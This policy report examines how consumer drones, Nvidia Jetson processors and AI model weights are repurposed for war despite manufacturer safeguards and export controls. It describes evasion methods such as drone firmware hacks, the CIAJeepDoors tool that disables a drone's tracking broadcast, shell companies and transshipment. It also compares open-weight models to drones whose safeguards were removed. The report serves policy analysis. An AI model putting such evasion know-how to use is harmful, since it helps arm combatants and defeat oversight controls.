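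Other forces copied the idea quickly. Iraqi troops were dropping bombs from quadcopters by April 2017, and that October Mexican police arrested four men who had a drone rigged with an explosive.

### Ukraine and the drones without a manufacturer

Ukrainian soldiers were already buying DJI's Mavic drones, at about $2,000 each, before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Both armies used them in great numbers after the invasion. The researcher Faine Greenwood compiled a database of drones seen in the war, and DJI had made 59 percent of those she could identify, according to OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023).

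By then, fighters could buy a release device online instead of building one, according to Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays*. Sellers often market these droppers to fishermen for dropping bait. The pilot triggers the dropper with the switch for the drone's bottom light, so a warning that the light is on can identify a bombing flight in leaked footage. Many users also alter the drone's built-in software, or firmware, to make the drone harder for the enemy to find. A Russian package called "1001" is especially popular. Fewer of these hacks work on drones from Autel, DJI's main rival.

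But first-person-view (FPV) drones soon became the most common weapon. The pilot flies one through video goggles and usually crashes it into the target. Builders assemble them by hand from hobby electronics, mostly Chinese, and attach a warhead. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), a public discussion held that May, Kateryna Bondar put their average cost at $200 to $1,000 and their range at five to 15 kilometres. Builders also choose the radio link, and if jamming defeats it, they can replace it with an optical fibre that connects the drone to its pilot. Ukrainian makers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres for fibre-optic drones, though the weight of the cable reduces the amount of explosives they can carry.

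An FPV drone therefore has no manufacturer in the sense that a Mavic does. No company can update it, make the owner log in or refuse to service it, because the company that made the motors did not assemble the aircraft.

Bondar said Ukraine produced around 800,000 drones in 2023 and two million in 2024, and would produce up to five million in 2025. The analyst Samuel Bendett estimated that Russia used up to four million drones in 2024, and Ukraine about 1.5 million. Some of the drones Russia used were imports, so his estimate doesn't measure Russian output, but it is far above the roughly 2,000 drones Russia had at the start of the invasion. CSIS found that Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation sets targets of 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, which must exclude most of the cheap ones.

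### No-fly zones in software

DJI's drones used to carry a map of restricted zones around places such as airports and military bases. A drone would not take off inside a zone, and would slow down and hover if it reached the edge of one. VICE News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons* reported that DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to the map towards the end of February 2017. A DJI spokeswoman did not say whether anyone had asked for the change. She said DJI had designed the system to tell pilots about airspace restrictions, not to police them or stop deliberate misuse.

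The Islamic State reportedly got around the restriction by altering the software or covering the drone's GPS receiver with aluminium. Rassler doubts that anyone has established whether these methods worked. The timing suggests the zones had little effect, since the bombing peaked that spring, after DJI had introduced them. Reported sightings fell to seven in September, but by then the group had lost Mosul, and American aircraft had bombed its drone workshops and killed eight commanders who ran the programme. The zones may have contributed to the decline, but the available record does not separate their effect from that of the air strikes. They also applied to everyone in the area, including, at least in principle, the Iraqi troops who had begun to bomb the Islamic State with the same drones.

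In May 2017 DJI announced a stronger measure, requiring owners to log in and activate each drone. An unactivated drone would not send live video and would stay within 50 metres of the pilot and 30 metres of the ground, making it nearly useless to a bomber. But ordinary hobbyists were already learning to bypass DJI's limits, and in August Murison (2017) reported in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* that the company had responded with a firmware update. DJI also warned that its warranty would not cover damage from unauthorised changes, which probably deterred few of the people attaching grenades to its drones.

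DJI later gave up much of this control voluntarily. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the company has stopped blocking flights over American airports and military bases. Hunterbrook has links to investors, and these may influence which companies it investigates.

Serial numbers and activation records were more useful than the zones because they helped investigators trace where captured drones came from. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, linked nine Islamic State drones to seven retailers. One had been bought through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated in Britain that November, and investigators found it soon afterwards in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar. The buyer may have used a VPN to disguise where it was activated, but the trace still identified a seller. Some retailers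 had sold to the group repeatedly over a long period.

### AeroScope

DJI drones also broadcast a signal that reveals where their pilots are. According to DroneDJ, the company sold a receiver called AeroScope that picks up each DJI drone within about 30 miles and shows its serial number, position, height and speed, along with the pilot's location. DJI meant it for police and airports, but in Ukraine an army could use the same information to kill the pilot with artillery.

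Ukrainian officials believed that Russian units were using AeroScope, DJI's drone-detection system, against Ukraine from the first weeks of the invasion. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, publicly demanded that DJI block the products that were helping Russia. DJI replied that the AeroScope function "cannot be turned off", according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). Ukrainians also complained that their own AeroScope units were failing while Russia's worked. A DJI spokesman acknowledged faults, suggested that long losses of power or internet had caused them, and denied any deliberate downgrade (PetaPixel, *DJI Denies Throttling Ukrainian Army Drone Tech Amid Rumors*, 2022).

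DJI was wrong about the broadcast function, because drone researchers had found in 2018 that its firmware contained a command for switching the signal off. In early May 2022, programmers released CIAJeepDoors, an open-source program that sends this command. A pilot plugs a small black box into the drone's USB port and waits for a green light, after which the drone flies as before but without the broadcast. Within weeks, Ukrainian soldiers began to receive new DJI drones whose firmware no longer accepted the command. Updating an older drone could also restore its broadcast.

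Some pilots therefore avoided updates. Bellingcat found an app version from before the end of May 2022 in a picture that a self-described Ukrainian marine posted in November 2023. The picture may have been old, but Bellingcat notes that fighters deliberately keep outdated software for this reason. Updates were DJI's main way of influencing a drone after sale, and they worked only if the owner accepted them.

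The argument over who should have AeroScope units also mattered less than it first seemed, because anyone with suitable equipment could build a receiver. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed that he could read the drones' signal in plain text, although DJI had told the technology site The Verge that it was encrypted. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) then confirmed that the signal was unencrypted in both of the radio protocols DJI used. Open-source receiver programs soon appeared, along with others that fake signals from nonexistent drones. DJI eventually discontinued AeroScope, as Mezha.Media (2023) reported, but this didn't affect home-made receivers.

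AeroScope probably harmed military users of DJI's drones more than any of the company's other measures, by exposing pilots to shelling. Nobody knows how many pilots died this way, but a spokesman for one Ukrainian unit said Russian forces could find its operators and begin targeting them within five or six minutes.

### The halt in sales and the resale trade

In a statement dated 21 April 2022, DJI (2022) repeated that it neither sold drones for war nor serviced drones that it knew armies were using. It said it would drop dealers who sold to customers "who clearly plan" military use. Five days later, DJI (2022) suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations.

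DJI gave more than one reason for suspending sales in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesman said the company wanted to make a statement about its principles (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). A spokesperson would not give Caixin a specific reason, but said the review covered the laws of several governments, including China's Export Control Law (*Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine*, 2022). DJI later said it had halted sales to try to keep its drones out of the conflict.

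DJI's halt on sales to Russia and Ukraine did not stop its drones from reaching Russia. IStories, OCCRP's Russian partner, traced one supply route through Kazakhstan, which is in a customs union with Russia, so goods cross the border without customs checks. A company called Aspan Arba registered in Kazakhstan in the month of the halt and became an official DJI dealer. It had the same owner as Nebesnaya Mekhanika, a large Russian seller of DJI drones. In 2022 Nebesnaya Mekhanika imported more than 500 drones from Aspan Arba, and its customers included groups raising money to equip Russian units. DJI said it had told its distributors everywhere to block sales to Russia and Ukraine, and that it did not renew its arrangement with Aspan Arba in 2023.

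According to the investigation, Aspan Arba received licences to import more than 18,000 DJI drones for $45 million, or about $2,500 each. But Kazakhstan's recorded drone imports from all sources were worth slightly under $5 million in 2022, enough for about 2,000 drones at that price. Either most of the licensed drones had not arrived by the end of the year or the trade statistics missed them. The licences show only what the dealer was allowed to import, so the customs records of 500 drones are better evidence of what reached Russia by this route.

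Three years after the halt, Bendett said at the CSIS event that Russian soldiers were still raising money for Mavics and could buy them from many shops and websites. When the moderator suggested that China had cut off both armies, Bendett answered, "No, not really." He called the drones irreplaceable because Russia had failed to produce an equivalent. The halt presumably added a dealer's margin and some delay to each purchase, though nobody seems to have measured either. It also ended whatever direct contact DJI had with its largest group of military users.

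Makers of FPV parts face the same problem but have fewer ways to address it. iFlight, which sells FPV drones and equipment, has published a list of promises almost identical to DJI's and has told its distributors not to sell in conflict zones. A distributor who follows this instruction can refuse a customer who gives an address in Donetsk, but has no such warning when a hobby shop in a third country orders a box of motors.

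### China's export controls

China supplies most of the world's small drones and their parts, so its government could in principle do what DJI could not. On 31 July 2023 it announced two sets of export controls. One covered parts, including drone engines with a continuous power above 16 kilowatts, infrared imagers, imaging radar and target-marking lasers, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *关于对无人机相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (2023). The other covered complete drones for at most two years from 1 September, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 539/2023* (2023).

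A translation in sUAS News' *China* (2023) gives the test for complete drones. An exporter needed a licence for a drone that met all of these conditions:

- it could fly under control beyond the operator's sight;
- it could stay up for at least 30 minutes;
- it weighed more than seven kilograms at take-off, or more than four when empty;
- it had at least one listed feature, such as a device for dropping loads, a sensitive infrared camera or support for attachments without authentication.

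The listed features are well chosen for limiting the conversion of drones into weapons. The Islamic State added dropping devices to its drones, and a drone that accepts only authenticated attachments is harder to arm. But the weight threshold excluded the drones that soldiers used most. A Mavic weighs about a kilogram, a typical FPV drone is also well below the limit, and the motors on such drones produce far less than 16 kilowatts. The rules restricted large professional and agricultural aircraft, some of which Ukraine uses as heavy bombers, and left most of the trade to a broader clause.

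This clause is an end-use control, which depends on the purpose of a sale, not the product's specifications. It forbids exporting any drone, however small, if the exporter "knows or should know" that the buyer will use it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. In July 2024 China ended the temporary controls on consumer drones a year before their time limit and added precision inertial sensors to the list of controlled parts (Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024)). It kept the end-use ban, which WorldECR (2024) quotes in full. The ban's effect depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. A Kazakh dealer that says it supplies mines and farms gives an exporter no obvious reason to refuse, and an exporter who wants the sale has little reason to ask more.

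Little good evidence exists on how these rules affected prices or delivery times. The available figures suggest they did not cut off supply. Ukraine's output rose two and a half times in 2024, the first full year of the controls, while FPV builders still depended mainly on Chinese electronics. FPV drones still cost only hundreds of dollars in 2025, and Bendett said DJI's products had become very cheap. But output might have grown faster without the rules, and Ukrainian buyers may have paid more for particular parts, such as infrared cameras, even if average prices did not show it.

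Both armies have looked for substitutes, with mixed results. Bendett explained that a domestic alternative to a Mavic needs domestic components, which can make it considerably more expensive, and that the models in service don't fully replace it. Russia's draft strategy sets a target for Russian companies to meet at least 75 percent of national demand by the end of the decade, so its planners evidently expect to need imports for some time. Some of the apparent progress is only relabeling; Bellingcat found that Russians had put the brand name "Patriot" on a Chinese Autel drone.

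In December 2024, journalists asked China's commerce ministry about reported restrictions on drone exports to the United States and Europe. A spokesman replied that China had always strictly controlled dual-use goods (Global Times, *MOFCOM stresses legitimate regulation on exports of dual-use items including drones*, 2024). Such restrictions would affect Ukraine's suppliers as well as American hobbyists. A government that controls a supply chain can use it for its own purposes, and keeping civilian products from being turned into weapons may not be the main one.

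### American limits on foreign drones

In December 2025 the US government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee present this as a late response to dependence on DJI, whose drones American police forces, farmers and power companies had already adopted. Like the $5 billion programme Congress funded to remove Huawei equipment from American telephone networks, the restriction was meant to protect American owners from risks in Chinese products. It can reduce the number of Chinese drones used in the United States, but it does not stop a workshop in Donetsk from buying parts from Shenzhen.

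| Control | Stopped conversion? | Slowed it or raised its cost? | Revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zones and forced activation | No sign of it | Somewhat, for users without altered software | No |
| Serial numbers and activation records | No | Only if sellers acted on the findings | Yes, after capture |
| AeroScope | No | Yes, by endangering pilots | Yes, to anyone with a receiver |
| DJI's halt in sales | No | Probably, through resellers' margins | Only when reporters obtained customs data |
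| China's export controls | No | Probably for large drones and listed parts; unmeasured | Perhaps to Chinese officials, through end-user certificates |
| US restrictions of December 2025 | Not their purpose | Not abroad | No |

### How far a model file resembles a drone

The House committees compare DJI's drones with Chinese AI models. They argue that models are the harder problem because an owner can remove a camera drone, while a model can end up in other products under a new name. For repurposing, the most important difference is how often the user needs to be supplied.

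An army that crashes its drones into targets has to keep buying them. At two million a year, it needs about 5,500 a day, so even a control that blocks only some purchases can matter. If a control blocks nine out of ten attempts, a unit that orders 20 drones gets two on average. The same control would do much less to keep the unit from getting an AI model. If the unit makes 20 independent attempts to download one, it has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one copy, which it can then duplicate for every machine it owns.

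DJI also kept some influence over its drones after sale. In this respect, the drones are closer to hosted AI models than to downloaded open-weight models, whose developers have no such influence. DJI could require a login, push an update and sell a receiver that located the pilot. Users found ways around all of these measures, but this took effort and some users failed.

CIAJeepDoors, a small free program that removed a safeguard from DJI's drones, is the one case in the drone war that matches open weights almost exactly. DJI could change the drones it had not yet sold, but it could not recall the program or make anyone install an update that defeated it. The designers of a model's safeguards are in the same position once somebody publishes a version of the model without its safeguards, except that they cannot fix the problem in a later shipment of hardware.

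The comparison with drones is less discouraging in two respects. First, a developer can decline to publish its next model, much as DJI stopped shipping drones. This matters if users want the newest abilities, so it would hurt a hacker who needs the best available model more than a drone builder whose small detector already recognises tanks. Second, when a guided drone hits its target, the camera and the small computer that ran the model are destroyed, even though the model survives on a server. The army has to buy replacements, and these parts do cross borders, including the American processors that Ukrainian investigators keep finding in Russian wreckage.

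## How export controls on dual-use parts are enforced and evaded

An export control requires a seller to get government permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods abroad. Governments license dual-use items instead of banning them because most buyers want them for civilian purposes. For example, the same processor can let a warehouse robot recognise a shelf or a drone recognise a fuel tank. American rules matter most here because American companies make more than half of the processors that Ukrainian investigators have identified in Russian drones.

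### What the rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export control system. Its control list is based on technical specifications, so a chip above a certain speed may need a licence for export to some countries, whoever the buyer is. BIS also applies end-use controls, which can cover parts too ordinary to be listed, as China's end-use controls do for small drones. End-user controls depend on the buyer, and the public BIS Entity List names companies and institutes that sellers may not supply without a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences.

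Exporters break the end-use rules only if they know where the goods are going, but the American definition of knowledge is broad. It includes being aware of a high probability, or deliberately not asking. The rules also apply after the first sale, so a dealer in Dubai who resells an American processor to Moscow needs an American licence, just as the original exporter would have. This is hard to enforce because American officials can't search a warehouse in Dubai without local help.

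After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS worked with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom on a shared list of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority List* has 50 six-digit customs codes in four tiers. The top tier is for goods that are critical to precision-guided weapons and that Russia doesn't make itself. In September 2023, BIS added seven codes for goods such as heavy bearings and navigation antennas, bringing the total to 45, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU announce updated list of controlled high priority items* (2023). BIS and its partners later added machine tools. Anyone sending a listed item to Russia or Belarus needs a licence, and in June 2024 BIS extended this requirement to another 522 codes for industrial goods.

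Customs codes are convenient because shippers already put them on their forms, but crude. A single code covers processors for both washing machines and missiles, so a customs officer who finds a match knows only that the shipment deserves a second look.

Sellers do most of the checking. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted* describes the information BIS wants exporters to collect from customers before selling goods under the nine highest-priority codes. BIS also supplied a sample form for customers to sign. In October 2024, BIS recommended that banks look for warning signs in the export transactions they handle (BakerHostetler, *Current State of U.S. Export Controls*, 2025). The European Union requires its exporters to prohibit resale to Russia in many contracts for sensitive goods.

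These checks depend on honest answers. A signed form makes it easier to prosecute a customer who lied, but it doesn't prevent the lie, and later resellers may never see it.

Officials also sometimes visit a buyer before granting a licence, to check that the business exists and could use the goods, and again after delivery, to check that the goods are still there. Visits after delivery are much more useful for a two-tonne machine tool than for a small circuit board, which a dealer can usually sell to a third country without a licence, so no official knows there is anything to visit. Deliberate violations of the American rules carry up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to be able to bring the defendant to court.

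### From a $249 board to a cruise missile

Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin, a computer smaller than a bank card, for robots, cameras and factory machines. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives its price as $249 and its intended buyers as developers and students. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), from a lawyer's newsletter.

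Russian engineers were using Jetsons before the Orin version became common. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies a Jetson in an attack drone, and CSIS identifies an older model, the TX2, in a Zala drone. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in the V2U, and later that month it added an Orin developer kit found in a Shahed attack drone to its public database (War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025)). Nvidia has confirmed that modules photographed in recovered Molniya drones, the type used in the July strike on Zaporizhzhia, were Jetson Orins.

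The V2U's Orin module was connected and powered through a carrier board made by the Chinese company Leetop. Most accounts call the board an A603, but Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) calls the computer an A203. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* also lists a Chinese motor, batteries, storage drive and laser sensor. CSIS reports that the drone's software runs a trained version of YOLOv5, one of the public YOLO detectors. If that is right, the V2U combines a released model with a module that Russia should not have been able to buy.

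The quantities are small for the electronics trade. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected V2Us, said in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day. At one module each, Russia would need 11,000 to 18,000 modules a year, which would cost $2.7 million to $4.5 million at the $249 price.

The cruise missile provides the best evidence of when the parts reached Russia. On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced that the S-71M Monochrome, a new air-launched missile, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module (*Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*). According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine Says Nvidia Jetson Gear Found in Russian S-71M Missile*, Nvidia released this version a year after leaving Russia, so the module can't have come from stock that Russian dealers held before the war. Nvidia said that many resellers offer pre-owned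 Jetsons and that it cannot track products after selling them.

The processor may well have been new when it reached Russia. A second-hand sale is possible, but the dates leave little time for a first owner. The processor's markings show that it was packaged as recently as October 2025 (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*). Within about ten months, it had been put on a module, sold, brought into Russia and built into a missile, and Ukrainian investigators had recovered the wreckage.

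No public account follows a single module all the way from Nvidia to a weapon. The evidence for each link varies:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia or a distributor sells the module to a first buyer | Inferred; no public record names the first buyer of a recovered module |
| A Chinese company makes the carrier board | Documented for the V2U by the board itself; who sold it to Russia is inferred |
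| An intermediary ships the module to Russia | Documented in customs data for Nvidia goods in general; inferred for the recovered modules |
| A Russian company passes it to the weapon's builder | Mostly inferred; Ukrainian intelligence has named two Russian and two Chinese companies in the V2U's supply chain |
| The builder installs it in the weapon | Documented by photographs and markings |
| The module runs software that recognises targets | Documented for the Molniya from recovered software; reported for the V2U; inferred for the missile |

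Internal files from the Russian drone maker Albatros, obtained by the activist investigators InformNapalm, suggest more direct contact. UAS Vision's *NVIDIA Technology Found in Russian Military Drones* reports the group's conclusion that Albatros had worked with Nvidia since at least 2016. It also mentions an invitation to an Nvidia conference, dated 26 February 2024, when Albatros was under American sanctions. The emailed invitation might mean only that Albatros was still on an old contact list, and it does not show that Nvidia sold Albatros anything after March 2022.

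### What the recovered parts show

In December 2023, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP (2023), opened a public database of foreign parts found in weapons, with just over 2,000 entries. Military intelligence now maintains it on the War & Sanctions portal. War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons on 27 June 2025 and 6,377 components from 214 weapons by 13 November 2026.

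Most of this growth comes from investigators taking apart more kinds of weapon, since there were about 29 entries per weapon in June 2025 and about 30 in November 2026. The database can't show whether the flow of parts into Russia is growing. Investigators add entries, and the total almost never falls. Each entry describes a type of part found in a type of weapon, not the number that Russia bought. Jackson counted nine entries for Nvidia, which could stand for nine modules or for tens of thousands.

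The database is better evidence of where the designs come from. Its January 2026 version listed over 5,350 components. From these, CSIS picked out 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total. CSIS counted every processor that could in theory run AI software, so many of the 465 probably did something simpler, such as controlling a motor.

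These shares classify parts by where the manufacturer is headquartered, not by the route they took to Russia. An American company's chip that was made in Taiwan and sold through a dealer in Shenzhen still counts as American. CSIS also concludes that China has become the main channel through which the parts reach Russia. The shares therefore show that Russia depends on American designs, but not that American exporters are the ones breaking the rules.

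Russia has replaced American parts in some equipment but not in other, similar equipment. Ukrainian intelligence once took apart a Russian antenna that resists jamming and found that only two of its 15 components were American and most were Chinese. In October 2026 it examined the Kometa, another Russian anti-jamming device, and found mostly American parts, according to Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that about half of the components in the jet-powered Geran-3 drone also come from American manufacturers.

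### Shipments through third countries

In 2024 Reuters used customs data from the research group C4ADS to report that about $17.6 million in Nvidia goods had entered Russia from Hong Kong sellers between August and December 2023. Jackson, who summarises the report, notes that the shipments included Jetson TX2 systems and that the records don't prove that every shipment was illegal.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle published a broader study of customs records in December 2026. It found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, through more than 300 companies in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*). Most of the products were already under American or European sanctions. The total covers all Nvidia goods, so Jetsons may be a small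 part of it.

The €100 million (about $108 million) averages just under $2 million a month over the nearly five years since the invasion. The Hong Kong sellers alone were shipping $3.5 million worth of goods a month in late 2023. The trade may have shrunk since then, but the figures come from different data sets, and either set could be missing shipments that sellers mislabeled.

Most of the 300 companies Yle identified shipped Nvidia products to Russia only once. Nearly 80 of them were later put on American or European sanctions lists (Faisal, 2026, *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions*). The main weakness of end-user controls is that officials have to find a company before they can list it, and by then a company that ships only once has already done so. Its owners can register another company for much less than an investigation costs.

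An existing company can serve as a shell for evading export controls. Finnish Customs investigated a firm in North Karelia that had dealt in wooden art and tourism and had exported nothing before the war. In 2022 and 2023 it allegedly supplied Russia with chips, processors and connectors worth €2.7 million, according to Helsinki Times' *Finnish firm linked to Russia arms exports under criminal probe*. Ukrinform's *Finland probing company suspected of selling sanctioned goods to Russia* reports that the company bought the parts in the United States, Europe and China and resold them to firms in the EU and Hong Kong, but that some went directly across the Finnish border. Any supplier that had checked the company's background would have had reason to question its orders for processors.

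Transshipment means sending goods through a country that doesn't apply the controls. Yle's records include a cargo of Nvidia computer equipment that went from Turkey to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. The Finnish logistics firm named in the documents denies breaking the rules and says EU customs authorities cleared all its shipments. The same method works for products other than chips. About €6 million of parts for Finnish Wärtsilä engines reached Russia between 2023 and 2025, and one of the main intermediaries was in Tbilisi, according to The Insider's *Investigation finds Russia built global network to obtain Finnish-made engine parts*.

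Some exporters give a false destination or purpose. Finnish prosecutors are considering a case in which a company sent 135 trucks and 29 trailers, worth €17.5 million in total, to Russia. According to Duane Morris' *Finland investigation into exports of 135 trucks to Russia referred to prosecution* (2026), the company declared that the vehicles were going through Russia to Kazakhstan and Turkey, but investigators found that they had stayed in Russia. Smaller goods, such as circuit boards, would be easier to misdeclare.

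People avoid the controls by substitution when a buyer switches to a similar part from a company that still sells to Russia, or when a seller labels a controlled part as something ordinary. TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* points out that governments built export controls around large, traceable defence contracts, and that each extra reseller makes a small civilian part harder to trace.

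### Measuring what the controls prevent

Wreckage contains only the parts that got through, so it can't show whether sanctions have failed, even though each new module found there leads someone to say they have. Suppose a drone factory wants 1,000 modules a month and the controls hold it to 400. Investigators will still find modules in crashed drones, and the database will contain the same entry as if the factory had received all 1,000. A fair test would compare what Russia obtained with what it would have obtained without the controls, including the price, delay and quality of the parts.

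CSIS found that direct exports of chips and microelectronics from Western and allied countries to Russia fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. The controls therefore made Russian companies replace ordinary distributors with chains of unfamiliar intermediaries, which tends to be slower and more expensive even when it works.

There is little evidence on how much money and time export controls add for Russian weapons builders. They presumably pay resellers more than $249 for a Jetson. If they pay three times that, the extra $500 makes no difference to a cruise missile, but it could double the price of a cheap FPV drone. Higher prices may therefore keep the better processors out of the most numerous weapons, a benefit the database can't show.

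The delay caused by export controls is even harder to measure. The missile's processor took at most ten months to go from the factory to a Ukrainian laboratory, so the controls cannot have delayed it for long. Buyers of larger chips may have had more trouble. An investigation cited by RBC-Ukraine found that when one smuggling channel for data-centre chips ran short, Chinese intermediaries tried to order from an American company, which refused because it feared prosecution. Deterrence worked as intended in that case, but it stopped only one order.

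Ukrainian intelligence argues that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own. The agency has an interest in saying so because it wants stronger sanctions, but its claim is supported by Russia's continued use of smuggled American computers in new designs, which would be unnecessary if Russia had good alternatives. Russia's security service also seems to consider the subject sensitive. In November 2026 it classified information about foreign components in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026).

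A more troubling problem for the controls is that Russia may not need a Jetson at all. A small version of YOLOv5 takes about 16.5 billion arithmetic operations to process one image, so 30 images a second require about half a trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates even the cheapest Orin at tens of trillions. The real speed is always lower than the rated one, and drones also have to navigate, but a much weaker Chinese board could run the same detector. The Ukrainian database of recovered parts already lists Firefly and FriendlyELEC, two Chinese makers of small single-board computers. Russian engineers may prefer the Jetson because its better software saves them work, but losing it would probably only slow them down.

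Prosecutions are the easiest effect to count. Duane Morris reports that Finnish Customs handled 58 cases between the start of 2025 and March 2026, and the chief executive of another Finnish company in Yle's investigation faces charges over Nvidia chips supplied to Mayak. But the cases move slowly. The trucks left Finland in 2022 and 2023, and customs officers passed the file to prosecutors only in 2026. One of the two suspects in the North Karelia case is in Russia, out of reach. Finland borders Russia and takes these cases seriously. No comparable enforcement is visible in Hong Kong, though far more of the chips pass through it.

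### When a control on parts is effective

Export controls are more effective when a part has few suppliers, because officials have fewer companies to monitor. They also work better when buyers need a steady supply, as armies do with drones, since each order gives officials another chance to intervene. If the part is traceable, investigators can work back from the wreckage to a seller. Losing access to a part sets a buyer back more when the substitutes are poor. Cooperating states can block shipments rerouted through other countries, and enforcement agencies need enough staff to act before a shell company disappears.

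The Jetson meets the first two conditions and part of the third. Its markings identify the maker and the date, but the portal's record for the Shahed's developer kit lists no supply chain and includes a request for information about it. Nvidia could narrow this gap by recording which distributor received each serial number and requiring distributors to keep the same records for their buyers. War & Sanctions urges manufacturers to map their supply chains whenever someone finds their parts in a weapon, and to include resale checks in their contracts.

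Model weights meet fewer of the conditions, and mostly before release, provided that no rival model of the same quality is already public.

| Condition | Small drones | Processors such as the Jetson Orin | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Present for finished drones, where DJI dominates; absent for FPV parts | Present at the factory; absent among resellers | Present before release; absent afterwards |
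| Repeated purchase | Present; armies use them up | Present; each guided drone destroys one | Absent; one copy is enough |
| Traceable object | Present for DJI drones; absent for FPV drones | Present for maker and date; absent for the route | Absent; copies carry no serial number |
| Poor substitute | Present for the Mavic; absent for FPV drones | Absent for small detectors; present for heavier computing | Absent for small vision models; sometimes present for the most capable language models |
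| Cooperating states | Absent; Chinese parts reach both armies | Present among the US, EU, Japan and UK; absent in China and Hong Kong | Absent; American and Chinese developers both publish weights |
| Funded enforcement | Absent along most resale routes | Present in countries such as Finland, but slow; absent on the main routes | Absent; no agency inspects what users do with downloaded weights |

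## How export-control law treats model weights

Export-control law covers files as well as goods. A company that emails a controlled blueprint abroad needs a licence, just as it would to ship a controlled part, so in principle the law can also cover a model's weights. However, most of the law stops applying once a developer publishes the weights.

### When weights count as software or technology

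Most Western control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on the arms and dual-use items they will license. Its lists have no general entry for model weights. But they also control software and technology related to each listed item, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that weights can fall into either category.

Software needs a licence if a control list describes it directly, or if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. An object detector trained to find cars in street photographs doesn't meet this test, but a version retrained on infrared images so that a controlled missile can find tanks probably does. Fine-tuning is a kind of modification, so a derivative model can need a licence even if the original did not. SIPRI notes that some states interpret "specially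 designed or modified" more strictly than others, so the same file might need a licence in one country but not in another.

Export-control law defines technology as the information necessary to develop, make or use a product. The Wassenaar definition lists "models" as an example, alongside blueprints and formulae, although its drafters were presumably thinking of engineering models. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" to reach the performance for which states put the item on the list. Suppose a list covers guidance systems accurate to within ten metres. Weights that improve a system's accuracy from 30 metres to five are required, but a standard learning algorithm that photo apps also use is not.

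To apply these tests, SIPRI suggests looking at how developers made the model. Basic algorithms have too many uses to count as "required". Training data is more informative, because people collect and label it for a purpose. Many arms makers prepare or commission their own data, as Ukraine's drone companies do with battlefield pictures, and it is hard to argue that a model trained on labelled pictures of tanks is meant for civilian use. The tests work poorly for off-the-shelf models, which developers design for many uses and arms makers may adopt. SIPRI accepts that licensing every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt ordinary trade.

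Even a model that meets one of these tests is generally exempt if it is in the public domain.

States also have end-use controls, often called catch-alls, for items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Neither Russia nor China is under such an embargo, and both can veto any the Security Council considers. A government that wants to keep an ordinary model from either country's army therefore has to write its own broader rule.

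### The American exclusion for published files

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are BIS's rules on dual-use items. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (text current on 13 August 2026), unclassified software or technology is not "subject to the EAR" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website.

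The section has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR, and so do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. There is no exception for model weights, though BIS can evidently keep a public file under its rules if it chooses to.

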